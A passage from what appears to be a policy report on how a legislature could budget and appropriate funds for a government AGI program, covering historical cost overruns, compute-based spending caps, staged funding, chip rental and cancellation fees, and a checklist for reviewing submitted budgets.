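Early cost estimates for new technology have often been too low by more than either the American or the British reserves would cover. Butts and Linton cite a 1959 study by the research organization RAND, in which missiles cost on average 17 times their earliest estimates, or about six times after adjusting for inflation and changes in quantity. A Harvard study of 12 major defense projects found an average multiple of seven. An AGI agency could reasonably cite these cases to ask for a larger reserve. But the compute requirement is uncertain by three orders of magnitude, and even a 17-fold error is only 1.2 orders of magnitude.

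DARPA, the US military's research agency, had less success with its Strategic Computing Initiative. Levin and Maas report that it spent about $100 million a year from 1983 to 1993 "in pursuit of what we would now call AGI". That description is generous, since the planned products were particular military systems, such as a self-driving land vehicle. Levin and Maas conclude that DARPA had a primitive understanding of what AGI would involve and misjudged how close it was.

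This is the most relevant of the three cases because the program misjudged how far it was from its goal, rather than the price of known work. It doesn't show that a program today would fail in the same way. Even in 2010, the largest training runs used only about 1e18 FLOP, so DARPA couldn't have tested whether far more compute would help. A program today can test that directly, but it could still make DARPA's mistake, at much greater expense, if AGI is held back by something other than compute.

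Levin and Maas argue that the possibility of success is worth taking seriously even if nine attempts out of ten are premature. That may be right, but the payoff would have to be very large. If a $732 billion program has a one in ten chance of producing AGI, then AGI has to be worth more than $7.3 trillion to justify the cost.

### Ways to appropriate the money

A legislature that can't be certain how much compute AGI will require can still set a fixed budget and publish what that budget is likely to achieve. The table shows the likely results for four caps on total research compute. These results assume evenly spread odds and a research multiplier of 4 to 10, except in the last row, where the multiplier can be as low as 2.

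| Cap on research compute | Largest final run | Chance that it is enough |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 6e26 to 1.6e27 FLOP | 0% to 6% |
| $50 billion | 3e27 to 8e27 | 17% to 30% |
| $250 billion | 1.6e28 to 3.9e28 | 40% to 53% |
| $1.25 trillion | 8e28 to 3.9e29 | 63% to 86% |

A spending cap suits a finance ministry because it replaces the risk of overspending with a risk that the program fails, which the ministry can state in advance. But the stated chance of failure depends on someone's estimate of how much compute AGI is likely to need, and an agency that wants money has a reason to choose a favorable estimate. HM Treasury warns that assigning probabilities to scenarios can lend an analysis "spurious accuracy". It also asks for a switching value, the point at which a proposal stops being worthwhile. The agency can provide one without estimating probabilities by stating that a $250 billion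 program will fail if AGI takes more than 3.9e28 FLOP. Legislators can then ask outside experts how likely that is.

The first appropriation could cover one stage and set the conditions for funding the next. NASA makes a formal decision between phases and records it in a signed memorandum, and HM Treasury recommends decision trees for sequential choices that are expensive to reverse. For the 1e28 stage, the legislature could appropriate $133 billion, the amount that gives 70% confidence of completing the run. A later legislature can still ignore the conditions, but having them in place makes it harder to continue out of habit. Butts and Linton describe how the owners of a failing project feel bound by the money already spent, so that by the time the overrun is visible, cancellation has become unacceptable.

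Power plants and sites should have their own budget line, so that the legislature can approve them early and vote on the chips later. Other users could take over the power if the program ended. The budget should list this spending as preparation for a later stage that may not happen. Otherwise the agency can later argue that half-built power plants oblige the legislature to buy the chips.

For the chips, renting or reserving leaves the government freer to stop than buying does. Suppose the 1e27 run has failed, and the government wants to reserve $160 billion of compute for a 1e29 run before it knows the result of the 1e28 run. With the four equal cases, there is now one chance in three that the 1e28 run succeeds and the government cancels. If the supplier charges a 10% cancellation fee, the expected cost of canceling is:

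1/3 × 10% × $160 billion ≈ $5.3 billion

Without a right to cancel, the government would have a one-in-three chance of owing $160 billion for a run it no longer needed, an expected cost of $53 billion before it resold any of the compute. HM Treasury treats cancellation costs as contingent liabilities and says they should be included in the appraisal, so the $5.3 billion belongs in the budget from the start. The 10% is only an illustration, and in a tight market a supplier might charge far more to hold several million chips for a customer who may not take them.

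A government could also pay a company only when it reaches a milestone. This is attractive if the milestone is AGI, because the government pays nothing if the company fails. But a company that spends $160 billion on a training run with an even chance of success needs a prize of at least $320 billion to break even on average, and few companies could survive losing $160 billion.

HM Treasury advises giving each risk to the organization best able to manage it. No company controls how much compute AGI requires, so the government should keep that risk and pay contractors for things they can control. These could include a cluster that works by an agreed date, a promised level of utilization, and a model that reaches the test scores predicted for its size.

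The Special Competitive Studies Project proposes a national infrastructure bank that would offer low-interest loans, loan guarantees and equity investments. Guarantees can be expensive even though the government pays nothing at first. If it guarantees $100 billion of loans with an even chance of default, and can recover half the money after a default, the expected cost is $25 billion. The defaults would also tend to come when large training runs were giving disappointing results and the government's own program was in trouble.

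A reasonable budget would combine a capped first stage on rented chips, a separate line for power, and contractor payments tied to working equipment and completed runs. A government determined to keep pace with a rival would probably accept larger cancellation fees, or buy the chips outright, to be sure of getting them.

### Checking a submitted budget

GAO's general tests for cost estimates also apply to an AGI budget. EFCOG's *DOE G 413.3-21A Cost Estimating Guide* says GAO looks for estimates that are credible, well documented, accurate and comprehensive. To be credible, an estimate has to show how the total changes when its main assumptions change. Leotta (2019), in *GAO Updated New and Coming Best Practice Guides*, reports that programs typically fail to account for risk or to cross-check their methods, and often document too little for an outside analyst to reproduce the result.

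The checklist below adds the questions that matter most for AGI. The sample answers are for an imaginary program with a 20% chance that no amount of compute is enough.

| Question | An answer that a legislature could check | A warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as AGI? | Completes most of a set of month-long research projects to the standard of the program's staff | "AGI leadership" |
| How much compute might it take, and with which year's algorithms? | 1e27 to 1e30 physical FLOP with 2026 algorithms | One figure, or a range with no year |
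| What kind of budget is it? | Capped at $250 billion for research compute | A sum that matches a rival, presented as the cost of AGI |
| How much is for the final run? | 10% to 25%, with the planned trial runs listed | The final run's price given as the whole cost |
| What is the chance of success at each funding level? | 13% to 24% at $50 billion; 32% to 42% at $250 billion | Only the chance of finishing on budget |
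| When does the program stop? | After two 1e28 runs that fall well short of their predicted scores, or when the next run costs more than its chance of success justifies | "Subject to annual review" |
| Who has checked the figures? | An independent office that reproduced the total and varied the assumptions | The agency that will spend the money |

The Special Competitive Studies Project's memo is a serious proposal, but it leaves these questions unanswered. One of its moonshots is a "world-class AGI cluster" on a military base near Washington, under a general. The memo doesn't state which level of AGI the programs should reach, how much compute they need, what they would cost, or when they should stop. Those omissions are forgivable in a six-page memo to a president, which isn't meant to be a budget. The six-month steering committee of technologists and scientists that it also proposes could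 work out the missing answers before Congress voted on any large sum.
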